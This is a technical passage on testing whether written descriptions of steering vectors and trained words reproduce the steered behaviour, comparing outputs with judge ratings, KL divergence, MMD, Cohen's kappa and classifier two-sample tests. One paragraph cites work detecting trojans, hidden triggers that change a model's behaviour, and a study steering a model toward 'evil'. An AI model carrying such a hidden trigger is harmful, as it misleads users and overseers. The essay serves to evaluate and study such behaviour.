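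Most of this comes from particular replies in the questionnaire. Asked for an instruction that would cause the behavior, Gemma proposed answering every question with a word from a list that included "banana", "purple" and "algorithm". Another reply to that request described a philosophical chatbot named Zenith that writes 500 to 700 words at a time. Gemini used the first and dropped the second, so the description depended partly on which replies the summarizer treated as plausible. None of the twelve replies describes the answers as false, and the closest is a remark about "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". One reply does give a confident wrong answer, that the way to measure the water in a glass is with a really big spoon. That is probably closer to the word's learned meaning, but the description preserves only its tone, as "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused".

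A judge who rates only wrongness can give a 9 or a 10 to both "Lyon" and "banana" as answers to "What is the capital of France?" These are different kinds of failure, and a warning about the first matters more because a trusting reader might believe it. A discrimination test, in which a classifier or a person tries to tell the two sets of outputs apart, would quickly reveal the difference. So would simple measures that the rating leaves out, such as answer length or the share of complete sentences.

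The refusal description has a similar flaw. The training instruction was to refuse with a made-up excuse. The description instead specifies a rigid, procedural persona that gives vague or incomplete replies, sometimes with stray symbols, when the user's input contains "the 'neologism' placeholder". Ordinary questions don't contain that placeholder, yet the description closed 76% of the gap. A judge could easily count a vague, incomplete reply as a refusal, so the score doesn't establish that Gemma made up excuses like those in the training data.

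### How well the right instruction does

A score such as 76% is hard to interpret without knowing what a correct description would score. For the seven behaviors, the correct description is the instruction that produced the training data, but Hewitt and colleagues don't report how Gemma performs when prompted with it.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) ran this comparison in a follow-up on another model, Mistral 7B Instruct, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They trained one word for answers of under 50 words and another for answers suited to grade-school children. They tested both on 300 questions and also gave the untrained model the instructions that GPT-4o-mini had followed to write the training data.

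| Condition | Short answers: words | Gap closed | Child-friendly answers: rating out of 10 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| New word | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| Original instruction | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| Training data | 41.2 | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |

The original instruction serves as a known-instruction control. For child-friendly answers it closed 85.7% of the gap, so a perfectly accurate description could lose 14 points because Mistral follows the instruction less thoroughly than GPT-4o-mini did. Its effect was also about a quarter larger than the new word's. A tester who didn't know where the word came from might conclude that the description was exaggerated, when the word had been only partly trained to produce the behavior. For short answers, the instruction and the word gave nearly the same length, at 54.7 and 53.0 words.

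Park and colleagues also asked Mistral about its new words. It gave sensible synonyms, such as "brief" and "succinct" for the first word and "childlike" and "simple" for the second. It also invented terms for child-friendly answers, including "Poornessily", which it defined as making things easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to write the new word itself, which rarely appeared in the answers it was trained on. They report no plug-in scores for any of these words, so we don't know whether "Poornessily" would act as a machine-only synonym or as noise.

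Both papers work with behaviors that began as English instructions, so adequate descriptions certainly existed and the only uncertainty was whether the model would find them. However, Hewitt and colleagues also trained one word for a behavior with no obvious name: giving answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, by at least 0.03 nats per byte of text on average. The word produced such answers on about two-thirds of test questions, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. The plug-in evaluation doesn't include this word, though a description of it would have been especially interesting because nobody could have written one in advance. In a blog post, Hewitt acknowledges that it is still unknown when models can describe what they have learned, and suggests that they may do worse when a behavior is less tied to particular words.

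### The nearest thing to a round trip on a steering vector

No published study appears to have described a steering vector added at a later layer, prompted the model with that description, and compared the resulting outputs with the steered ones. The closest is *We're Talking Past Our Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses new words to describe steering vectors.

The researchers prompted for evil and normal answers to the same questions and used them to build a difference-of-means vector for "evil" at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge model gave the steered model's answers an average evil score of 92.89 out of 100. When the researchers asked the steered model for an instruction that would produce its behavior, the replies were partly incoherent because the vector interfered with the description as well as the behavior.

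The researchers got around this by training a new word on the steered outputs, removing the vector, and asking the model about the word. A judge model condensed the answers into one instruction. This instruction described something like masochistic existential dread, with evil as a minor part. A second word, trained on the prompted evil answers used to build the vector, was described as plainly evil. If the descriptions are reliable, which is quite doubtful, the steered outputs contained something that the prompted ones did not, even though both were supposed to be evil. The researchers repeated the experiment with other random seeds, traits and steering strengths, but for those runs they report only trait scores, coherence and similarity to the vector, not how often the description was of dread.

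They followed this up with a prompt for answers that were "dreadful but not evil", and measured two things. One was the judge's score for evil. The other was the projection of the answers onto the vector. To obtain it, they ran the unsteered model over each finished answer and measured how far the average activation $\bar h$ lay in the direction of the vector $v$:

$$\text{projection}=\frac{\bar h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

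The "dreadful" answers projected about as strongly onto the "evil" vector as the steered ones did, but scored only 18.71 for evil. The model described the sycophancy vector mainly as warmth. Answers prompted to be "warm but not sycophantic" also matched the steered answers' projection, while the sycophancy score fell from 89.13 to 55.37. The model described a hallucination vector as mysticism, and in that case the projection matched but the hallucination score didn't drop much.

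This is not a full round trip because the prompt adds "but not evil" to the description, and the low evil score is largely the result of that instruction. The post gives no score for the summarized instruction on its own. The researchers think the vector represents dread and that evil follows when the model expresses dread freely. If they are right, a prompt for dread with no ban on evil should score high for evil. The new word did score high, at 80.21, but it may carry some evil that its description leaves out. Running the unmodified description as a prompt would settle the question.

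The projection result is more informative, because answers with little evil in them lay as far along the "evil" direction as the steered answers did. A high projection is therefore poor evidence that a text is evil. The researchers caution that the dread answers came from a single detailed prompt, while the original evil answers came from five vaguer ones. In a fairer comparison, a single detailed prompt for "evil but not dreadful" answers separated them from normal text slightly less well than the dread prompt did, which mildly supports the researchers' view. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that models play villains melodratically and the training answers already sounded "emo". That might account for the dread, but it doesn't explain why the word trained on those same answers came out as evil.

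Work on sparse autoencoders has stopped at a similar point. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a large set of directions, called features, only a few of which are active on any given token. Researchers can steer with a feature's direction like any other vector, and language models routinely write descriptions of features, so these descriptions could also be tested as prompts. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sampled 300 features from each autoencoder, generated a description of each, and steered with the features that had valid descriptions, using three prompts per feature. GPT-5.1 then rated on a five-point scale whether the steered output was more closely related to the description than the unsteered output was. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) does turn vectors into prompts,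 sometimes using autoencoder features, but it finds the prompts by numerical optimization rather than by describing the vector.

The check with GPT-5.1 tests whether the steered text fits the description, but not whether prompting the model with the description produces similar text. If a feature makes the model write in the style of a nineteenth-century contract and its description is "legal language", the description passes because the steered text is clearly more legal than the unsteered text. But given the instruction "Use legal language", the model might write a modern privacy policy. Only comparing that output with the steered text would reveal that the description had left out the century.

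## Comparing output distributions

Next-token probabilities reflect every choice the model makes while writing, so they can reveal differences that a judge's rating can miss because nobody asked about them, such as the century a contract dates from. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of the difference between two sets of these probabilities.

### The definition, and why the order matters

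For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is how many times more probable token $i$ is under $P$ than under $Q$, and the sum averages the logarithm of this ratio over tokens drawn from $P$. One can think of the result as the average evidence a token drawn from $P$ gives that it came from $P$ rather than $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

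Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the KL divergence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector makes the model write an insult at 5% of the places where one would fit, and the prompted model does so at 0.01%. With only two outcomes, "insult" and "anything else", KL(steered‖prompted) is 0.262 nats and KL(prompted‖steered) is 0.051 nats. The first is about five times as large because the steered model regularly does something that the prompted model almost never does.

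In a round-trip test, KL(steered‖prompted) is most sensitive to behavior that the description left out, and KL(prompted‖steered) to behavior that it added. A tester who suspects both kinds of error should calculate both. Either divergence is infinite if its second distribution gives zero probability to an output that can occur under the first. Models give every token some probability, but many sampling settings discard improbable tokens, so the calculation should use the distributions from before any tokens are discarded.

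### Scoring the same tokens

There are far too many possible 200-token answers to sum over, but the divergence between whole answers breaks down into one term per token. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write out the proof for a steered and an unsteered model, and it works for any two models that write one token at a time. For steered and prompted answers it gives

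$$\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,p_d)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p_s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_s(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_d(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, as the *steered* model wrote it. This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Sample an answer with the vector on, and record the next-token distribution at each position.
2. Switch the vector off, put the description prompt in the context, feed the model the same answer token by token, and record its distributions.
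3. Do the same without the description prompt, to get the unsteered distributions.
4. At each position, calculate KL(steered‖prompted) and KL(steered‖unsteered), then average each over all positions and answers.

Teacher forcing means feeding a model a fixed text regardless of what it would have written itself. Heyman and Vandeputte used it to compare activations with and without a steering prompt. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, also hold the continuation fixed when they compare a prompt with a vector. Without teacher forcing, the two answers would soon contain different words, leaving no common position at which to compare them.

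The comparison has to include the token that ends the answer, since much of a brevity vector's effect is on that token's probability. Averaging over all tokens gives a 1,000-word answer twenty times the weight of a 50-word answer, so the total per answer is also worth reporting.

The fraction of divergence recovered is

$$1-\frac{\text{average KL(steered‖prompted)}}{\text{average KL(steered‖unsteered)}}.$$

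The fraction is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if the description prompt is no better than no prompt, and negative if the prompt makes things worse. The divergences have to be averaged across positions before dividing, because the vector has almost no effect at many positions, and a tiny change there produces an extreme ratio. If the prompt raises the divergence from 0.001 to 0.003 nats at one such position, the fraction is −2, even though the increase is only 0.002 nats.

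### Whose texts to score

The formula above uses texts from the steered model, while KL(prompted‖steered) needs texts from the prompted model. Computing either direction of the divergence on the other model's texts gives a number that may be useful but is not the divergence between the two sets of answers.

Suppose a vector makes the model open with an apology and then grovel for a paragraph. Scoring the unsteered model's texts would show a difference at the first token and little after it, because the grovelling only happens after an apology and those texts contain none. Entesari and colleagues measured how much their steered models deviated on text from the unsteered model, and they list among the paper's limitations that this does not directly measure the divergence between whole answers.

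Some researchers score neutral text instead. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering directions at matched strength, setting each to the same average KL on a set of neutral sentences. The paper warns that directions with equal divergence on neutral text may not disrupt a particular task equally. For a round-trip test, neutral text would mostly show side effects.

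With steered texts, once an answer contains three evasive sentences, even the unsteered model is likely to continue evasively, because it picks up the style from the text so far. Both averages then shrink toward the end of the answer. Zhu and Zhu found that steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, so the start of an answer can matter a great deal. Plotting the divergence by position would show whether a good average comes from the description or from a long stretch of easy tokens near the end.

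### A worked example

Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that the model gives them these probabilities:

| Condition | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Steered | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Prompted | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The divergence of steered from unsteered is

$$0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.7}+0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.2}+0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.547,$$

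and the divergence of steered from prompted is

$$0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.6}+0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.058.$$

The description prompt therefore recovers $1-0.058/0.547$, or about 89%, of the divergence. It gives token B the same probability as steering does, but leaves token C at its unsteered probability, which is half its probability under steering.

The two conditions are hard to tell apart from one token. If the token is equally likely to have come from either, the best possible guesser is right 55% of the time. More tokens provide more evidence, and over 200 tokens with these probabilities, the remaining divergence adds up to about 11.5 nats.

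One way to interpret 11.5 nats is through the accuracy of an ideal classifier that uses both distributions. It adds up $\log(p_s/p_d)$ over the tokens and labels the text "steered" if the total is positive. If the tokens are independent, the total averages 11.5 for a steered text, with a standard deviation of about 5.0, and −10.5 for a prompted text, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If we treat both totals as normally distributed, the classifier is right about 99% of the time. At 50 tokens, it would be right about 88% of the time.

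Here the description recovers most of the divergence, but the prompted texts can still be distinguished from the steered ones. Making them indistinguishable is a much stricter requirement. By Pinsker's inequality, a total divergence of at most 0.02 nats guarantees that no classifier can beat 55% accuracy on a whole answer. Over 200 tokens, that allows 0.0001 nats per token, and a description would have to recover about 99.98% of the divergence to meet this bound.

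The 11.5-nat total holds even though real tokens depend on one another, because the per-token terms still add up. The 99% figure, however, assumes independence. If most of the total came from a few answers to which the prompted model assigns almost no probability, a classifier would identify those answers with confidence but perform near chance on the others.

### How divergence grows with the size of a mismatch

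For two steering vectors that are close together there is a simple approximation. Entesari and colleagues derive it for vectors added to the last activation before the model converts it into token probabilities, with the text so far held fixed. For vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u\,\|\,\pi_v)\approx\tfrac12\,(u-v)^{\top}F\,(u-v),\qquad F=W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi_v)-\pi_v\pi_v^{\top}\big)W.$$

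Here $W$ is the matrix that turns an activation into one score per token, $\pi_u$ and $\pi_v$ are the next-token distributions under each vector, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The right-hand side equals half the variance, under $\pi_v$, of the changes in the tokens' scores. Raising every score by the same amount does not change this value, because the probabilities stay the same.

The approximation is accurate only for small differences. Its error is at most $\lVert W(u-v)\rVert^{3}$, which shrinks faster than the approximation itself as $u$ approaches $v$. If two vectors had produced the steered and prompted rows in the table above, the formula would give 0.047 nats, while the true value is 0.058. The error bound would be about 0.52, nine times the true value, which is too loose to be useful.

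The divergence also depends on a vector's direction. In one comparison on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, Entesari and colleagues optimized steering vectors to raise a reward score, with and without a penalty based on $F$. Without the penalty, the vectors' total length was 1.4 times as large (475 against 340), but the divergence was 3.4 times as large (162 nats per answer against 47.5, measured on the unsteered model's text). If the divergence depended only on length and the formula held, it would be expected to double.

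Because the formula squares the difference, the fraction recovered can be high even when a description falls well short of the vector's full strength. Suppose a description reproduces half of a weak vector's effect, so that $v=u/2$. The remaining difference is half as long, but the remaining divergence is a quarter as large, so the fraction recovered is 75%. Similarly, recovering 89% leaves about a third of the difference.

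Most steering vectors are added at a middle layer, and later layers can distort or amplify their effect. Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, derive a bound for that case. It also requires knowing how quickly the token scores change as the activation moves along the vector, and how much that rate itself changes. They estimate both from 50 examples and choose the steering coefficient so that KL(unsteered‖steered) at a token should stay below 0.001 nats, though it may exceed that limit because the calculation relies on estimates. Their vector for concise reasoning still shortened the reasoning on grade-school math problems by up to 67% without hurting accuracy. A long answer has many places to save a few words, so a small average divergence per token is weak evidence that the model behaves similarly under two conditions.

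A description prompt gives no single vector $v$ to put into the formula, because a prompt's effect varies from token to token, as Heyman and Vandeputte found. At any one position, the prompt shifts the last activation, and the formula would apply to that shift if it were small. But the tester can only find the shift by running the prompted model, which already gives the exact probabilities.

Zhu and Zhu partly answer whether a fixed vector can stand in for a prompt. They study a single attention head, the part of a layer that carries information between tokens, with the rest of the context frozen. They prove that, under a mild condition, some change to one existing token affects the head's output exactly as adding a prompt token would. The same change works for some later activations but not all, and the possible error grows in proportion to the distance from those where it works. In their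 experiments, longer prompts generally made the match worse. They leave open whether the result extends to a whole model.

### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) compared prompts by the KL divergence between their output distributions. They used no steering vector, but their set-up resembles a round trip in other ways. They took 100 prompts from the instruction dataset Alpaca and generated 100 answers to each with Vicuna-7B. They then used GPT-4 to generate prompts that could have produced those answers, much as a describer works from steered outputs. They also searched for prompts automatically, repeatedly swapping tokens to make the 100 answers more probable.

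They estimated the divergence between the original prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$ from the answers $d_1,\dots,d_n$ to the original:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i\mid p^*)-\log P(d_i\mid p)\big].$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the prompt that minimizes the estimate is the one that makes the answers most probable. In round trips, a tester can therefore rank several descriptions by how probable they make a set of saved steered texts, without running the steered model again. To measure how far the best description is from a perfect match, the tester also needs the first term.

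The search often produced gibberish that worked better than English. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 nats per answer. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7. When the search began from one of GPT-4's suggestions, its result was better than GPT-4's in 92% of comparisons. When it began from arbitrary tokens, its result was better in only 54%, so starting from readable text helped a good deal. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the results easier to read but less accurate.

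Melamed and colleagues call these prompts evil twins. They tested whether only the recognizable words mattered by replacing one token at a time with an "unknown" marker. Replacements generally changed the output more in the garbled prompts than in the originals, which suggests that the other tokens matter too. The garbled prompts also worked on other models. With GPT-4 as the grader, 75 of the 100 got a fully faithful answer from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

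Evil twins resemble the machine-only synonyms that Hewitt and colleagues found, and they raise the same problem on a larger scale. If KL divergence is the only criterion, a nonsense string can score better than a good description. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) found a similar problem in small networks trained to predict sequences of zeros and ones, where researchers could score every possible prompt up to a set length. Many prompts had a divergence close to zero. As the maximum length grew, the prompt with the best measured score became a less reliable guide to the correct one.

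### Tests that need only samples

Teacher forcing requires the next-token probabilities under both conditions. Whoever applied the vector can record them, but someone checking the result later may have only the saved texts. Deciding whether two sets of samples, such as these texts, came from the same distribution is called two-sample testing.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test to find out whether companies that sell access to an open model really run the published version. It uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Applied to steered texts $y_s$ and prompted texts $y_d$, this is

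$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,k(y_s,y_s')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y_d,y_d')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_s,y_d).$$

The function $k$, called a kernel, scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. If both sets come from one distribution, an answer is on average as similar to the other set as to its own, and the MMD is zero. To judge whether a measured MMD is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the labels "steered" and "prompted" many times and recalculate the MMD after each shuffle.

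The kernel that worked best with few samples counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Gao and colleagues tried it on five models, using 25 prompts to continue a Wikipedia passage and allowing up to 50 tokens per answer. The altered versions of each model either stored its weights at lower precision or carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test detected the alteration a median of 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected 16-bit precision, the mildest change, much less often. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

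A test that can often detect a change in numerical precision will probably also detect the difference between a vector and a prompt, given enough samples, so it would be expected to reject equality even for a good description. The size of the MMD is more informative. Gao and colleagues also use it to measure how far apart models are, and found that one service's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model (0.03) as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. In a round trip, one could compare the MMD between steered and prompted texts with the MMD between steered and unsteered texts.

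The resulting percentage could not be compared with a KL percentage. For the single token in the worked example, this kernel gives an MMD of 0.42 between steered and unsteered and 0.02 between steered and prompted, so the prompt recovers 95%. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so by that measure the prompt recovers 80%. Because the same three distributions give 80%, 89% or 95% depending on the measure, a percentage is hard to interpret unless the measure is named.

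The kernel also determines which differences the test can detect. If a kernel compares answers position by position, adding "Well," to the start of one shifts every later token and can make two nearly identical answers look unrelated. A kernel that checks only whether answers are correct would miss any change in style. Some kernels can in principle detect every difference, but they may need far more samples. For instance, a kernel that matches only exact duplicates may find none in a small set of long answers.

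A tester who has saved steered texts and can run the prompted model can use the rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025). For each prompt, the test takes one text from the system under test and typically 100 from a reference model, then ranks them using the reference model's probabilities. If both come from the same distribution, the tested text is equally likely to have any rank.

### What a divergence leaves out

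KL divergence depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not on what the tokens mean. Suppose the steered model writes "however" 90% of the time and "but" 10% of the time, and the prompted model does the reverse. The divergence is 1.76 nats, and it would be the same if the two words were "safe" and "unsafe".

In the full results from Melamed and colleagues, two prompts suggested by GPT-4 had similar divergences, though only one stayed close to the original's meaning. For "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", one of GPT-4's suggestions was "What measures can a city take to become more eco-friendly?", which means almost the same thing. Its divergence was 11.2 nats. Another original prompt asked for a definition of artificial intelligence in one sentence. GPT-4's suggestion dropped the one-sentence limit and added a reference to computer science, which would be a serious error in a description.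 Its divergence was 10.9 nats. The second divergence is probably larger per token, because one-sentence answers are short, but a reader can't tell from either number what changed.

A habitual phrase can also hide the difference a researcher is looking for. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared the first token of a model's answers across groups of prompts to try to detect a trojan, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior. With the trigger, harmful requests produced first tokens much *closer* to those for harmless requests than they did without it. This was mostly because answers to harmful requests without the trigger usually began with "Sorry", while answers in the other two groups often began with "Sure".

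Divergence can also be a poor guide to differences in performance. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of services on a set of programming problems and found only a moderate relationship between the MMD and the difference in accuracy ($R^2=0.392$). Two versions of Llama-3.1 8B both scored below 10%, but their outputs were very different because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote strings of exclamation marks.

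A tester can narrow the comparison by sorting answers into categories and calculating only the divergence between the category frequencies. If the steered model refuses 60% of requests and the prompted model refuses 58%, the divergence in refusals is about 0.0008 nats, even if the divergence between the complete answers is 11.5 nats. Sorting can't raise the divergence, so any divergence between categories is part of the full divergence. But the tester has to choose the categories and will miss differences that those categories don't capture. Training a classifier to tell the two sets of texts apart can reveal such differences, but the tester needs further evidence to decide which of them count against the description.

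## Telling steered from prompted text: classifiers, model judges and people

Two sets of answers can show the same trait equally strongly and still be easy to tell apart. In the plug-in evaluation, for example, false answers and random words both rated high for wrongness. A tester therefore has to check whether the steered and prompted outputs both show the trait and, separately, whether anyone can tell them apart. The second requirement is stricter, because outputs that nothing can distinguish must also show the trait equally.

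### Scoring the trait

A language model often does the scoring. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini gives each answer the three ratings described earlier, for the concept, the request and fluency. Wu and colleagues use a separate prompt for each rating and instruct the judge to ignore the other two qualities. For the concept rating, for example, the judge decides whether the concept is clearly present "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". The judge writes a short explanation before each rating, which worked much better than asking for the number alone.

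A single judge prompt covering both the concept and the instruction did not work, because the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. The fluency rating prevents a model from scoring well with disconnected words related to the concept and the instruction.

Jørgensen and Hansen combine the three ratings for each answer with a harmonic mean, then average the scores across answers. An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, one rated 1, 1 and 2 scores 1.2, and one with any zero scores zero. The order matters because averaging the ratings first can hide failures. If half the answers include the concept but ignore the request, and the other half do the reverse, all in perfect English, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2. The harmonic mean of those averages is 1.2, even though every answer scores zero.

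On this scale, prompts averaged 0.894 and difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.239. The vectors could have lost points on any of the three ratings, so the gap does not show that they produced less of the concept. A round-trip test should compare the ratings one at a time. An overall score of 1.2 can come from a weak concept in fluent text or a strong concept in clumsy text, and a description should match whichever the vector produced.

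Answers with the same concept rating can differ greatly. Wu and colleagues print several answers to a request to explain natural selection, all meant to express "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted answer and one steered with a sparse-autoencoder feature both received a 1 for the concept. The prompted answer compares nature to a sculptor and goes on to explain the beaks of birds, while the steered answer calls natural selection "a resounding success" and praises its enthusiastic participants.

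It also helps to read some answers next to their ratings, because the two may not match. Another printed example is about sunshine, picnics and laughter, never mentions natural selection, and is captioned as fluent but irrelevant. Its printed ratings are 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance. These are the same as the previous example's ratings, so they may be a copying error, but a tester who looked only at the numbers would conclude the opposite of what the text shows.

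Rating answers one at a time can't detect a lack of variety. *MAxBench* (2026) keeps the three AxBench ratings, with Qwen-3.6-27B as the judge, and adds a diversity score based on which instances of a concept appear across all steered outputs. If a vector makes every answer mention dogs, while the instruction "Mention animals" produces dogs, herons and beetles, every answer in both sets could earn a 2 for the concept "animals", even though "mentions dogs" would describe the vector better.

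Programs can score some simple traits, but they also make mistakes. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models a system prompt and a user message with conflicting instructions, for example one asking for the present tense and the other for the past tense. A program then classified each answer by which instruction it followed. The program for tense mostly counted past-tense verbs and labelled text without them as present tense. When asked for ways to save money, a steered Llama-3.1-8B wrote gloomy predictions such as "You will not be able to go on vacation". The program recorded this as following the present-tense instruction, although the text was in the future tense and gave no advice.

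A program that looked for present-tense verbs would have caught the error. Absence is a risky thing to score in general, because damaged text lacks nearly everything. With one steering vector, the answers appeared to follow the system prompt 27.6% of the time, while 98.3% of them were repetition loops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore labeled every answer for quality and calculated compliance only among the genuine ones:

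$$\text{genuine compliance}=\frac{\text{genuine answers that follow the system prompt}}{\text{all genuine answers}}.$$

By this measure, their best vector raised compliance from 13.2% to 53.0%. They also checked the scoring programs against the answers and revised 19 of the 41.

Filtering can bias a round-trip test. If the vector mostly breaks answers to hard questions, the remaining steered answers come from easier questions than the prompted answers do. The tester can avoid this by comparing answers only for questions with a genuine answer in both sets, and should report how many questions this removes.

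### Agreement on individual questions

A vector and a description prompt can produce a trait equally often but on different questions. This is a real possibility because steering is so uneven. Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions and measured how far each vector moved the model toward the answer that showed the behavior. The average effect was positive, but on about a third of the questions the vector moved the model the *other* way. The proportion ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. "Makes the model more agreeable" could be true of such a vector on average and false for one question in three. (They measured the model's preference between two answers, so the proportion in free text may be different.)

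The unevenness was partly predictable, since steering worked more reliably for behaviors where the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concludes that, for many behaviors, adding one fixed direction is too simple to approximate how the model represents them. An instruction doesn't have that limitation, so it may well work on questions where the vector fails. If a tester finds such questions, the description needs a condition stating when the vector has the described effect.

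To check for this, the tester labels every answer in both sets and counts the combinations. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| | Prompted: evasive | Prompted: direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered: evasive | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Steered: direct | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Each set is evasive 60% of the time, so a comparison of averages would report a perfect match. The two sets agree on 56 questions, but two unrelated sets with these averages would agree on about 52 by chance, because $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

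$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.56-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx 0.08.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here the description captures how often the vector makes the model evasive but gives almost no information about which questions it evades. If both sets had been evasive on the same 52 questions and direct on the same 32, and had differed on the other 16, with 8 in each direction, the averages would be the same but kappa would be 0.67.

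Random sampling limits the kappa a tester can expect. Suppose the steered model is evasive 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Two runs of this model would agree on about 70% of the questions, for a kappa of 0.38. The expected kappa would also be 0.38 for a prompted model with exactly the same probabilities, so the tester needs a second steered run for comparison. Generating ten answers per question in each condition and comparing the rates of evasion is more informative, but takes ten times as much compute.

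Kappa also becomes unhelpful when nearly every answer shows the trait. If each set is evasive on 95 questions out of 100 and the five exceptions are different, the sets agree on 90 questions but kappa is about −0.05. Five exceptions are too few to learn from. This is another reason to test at a moderate strength, where a good share of the answers could go either way. Questions that make even the unsteered model evasive raise the agreement without being evidence for the description, so the tester can leave them out or report them separately.

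### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

All of these scores depend on someone choosing a trait to measure, but a classifier can look for any difference between the steered and prompted outputs. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure for any two sets of samples. To apply it to a round trip, the tester labels the steered outputs 0 and the prompted outputs 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a test set. The tester then trains a classifier on the training set and measures its accuracy on the test set. If both sets of outputs come from the same distribution, the labels carry no information and the accuracy should be near 50%.

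With $n$ independent test texts and no real difference, the accuracy is approximately normally distributed around one half, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. For 200 texts that is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 56% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give the approximate chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call power. For a classifier whose true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$,

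$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-z/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^{2}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ sets the false-alarm rate (1.64 for a one-sided 5% test, 1.96 for a two-sided one).

The formula creates a trade-off in dividing the texts between training and testing. More training data usually makes the classifier more accurate, which raises $\epsilon$, but leaves fewer texts for the test, which lowers $n$. A simple classifier needs less training data, and although it can miss subtle differences, it can still do well. In one of their experiments, a network with a single layer of 20 neurons distinguished between two categories of conference papers in every repetition, using 216 test papers. When both samples came from the same category, it gave a false positive in only 0.2% of the repetitions.

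The steered and prompted models should answer the same questions, since a classifier could otherwise learn that cooking means "steered" and politics means "prompted". All answers to a question should go in either the training set or the test set, not both. Two answers to the same question are not fully independent, so the simple formula for the standard deviation may be slightly off. Randomly swapping the labels within each question and recalculating gives a safer estimate of what chance would produce.

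Accuracy well above 50% on new questions proves that the steered and prompted texts differ. Accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that they are the same, because a different classifier or more data might reveal a difference. The ideal classifier in the earlier worked example could identify almost every 200-token text, but it used the exact token probabilities, which a trained classifier doesn't have.

Two other comparisons make the classifier's accuracy easier to interpret. On two batches of steered outputs generated with different random seeds, accuracy should be about 50%, and if it isn't, there is a mistake in the procedure. Accuracy on steered against unsteered outputs shows how visible the vector's effect is. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on steered against unsteered outputs and 70% of the time on steered against prompted outputs, prompting with the description has removed much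 of the visible difference. If the first figure is only 72%, the same 70% means the description has removed almost none of it.

### How small the cues can be

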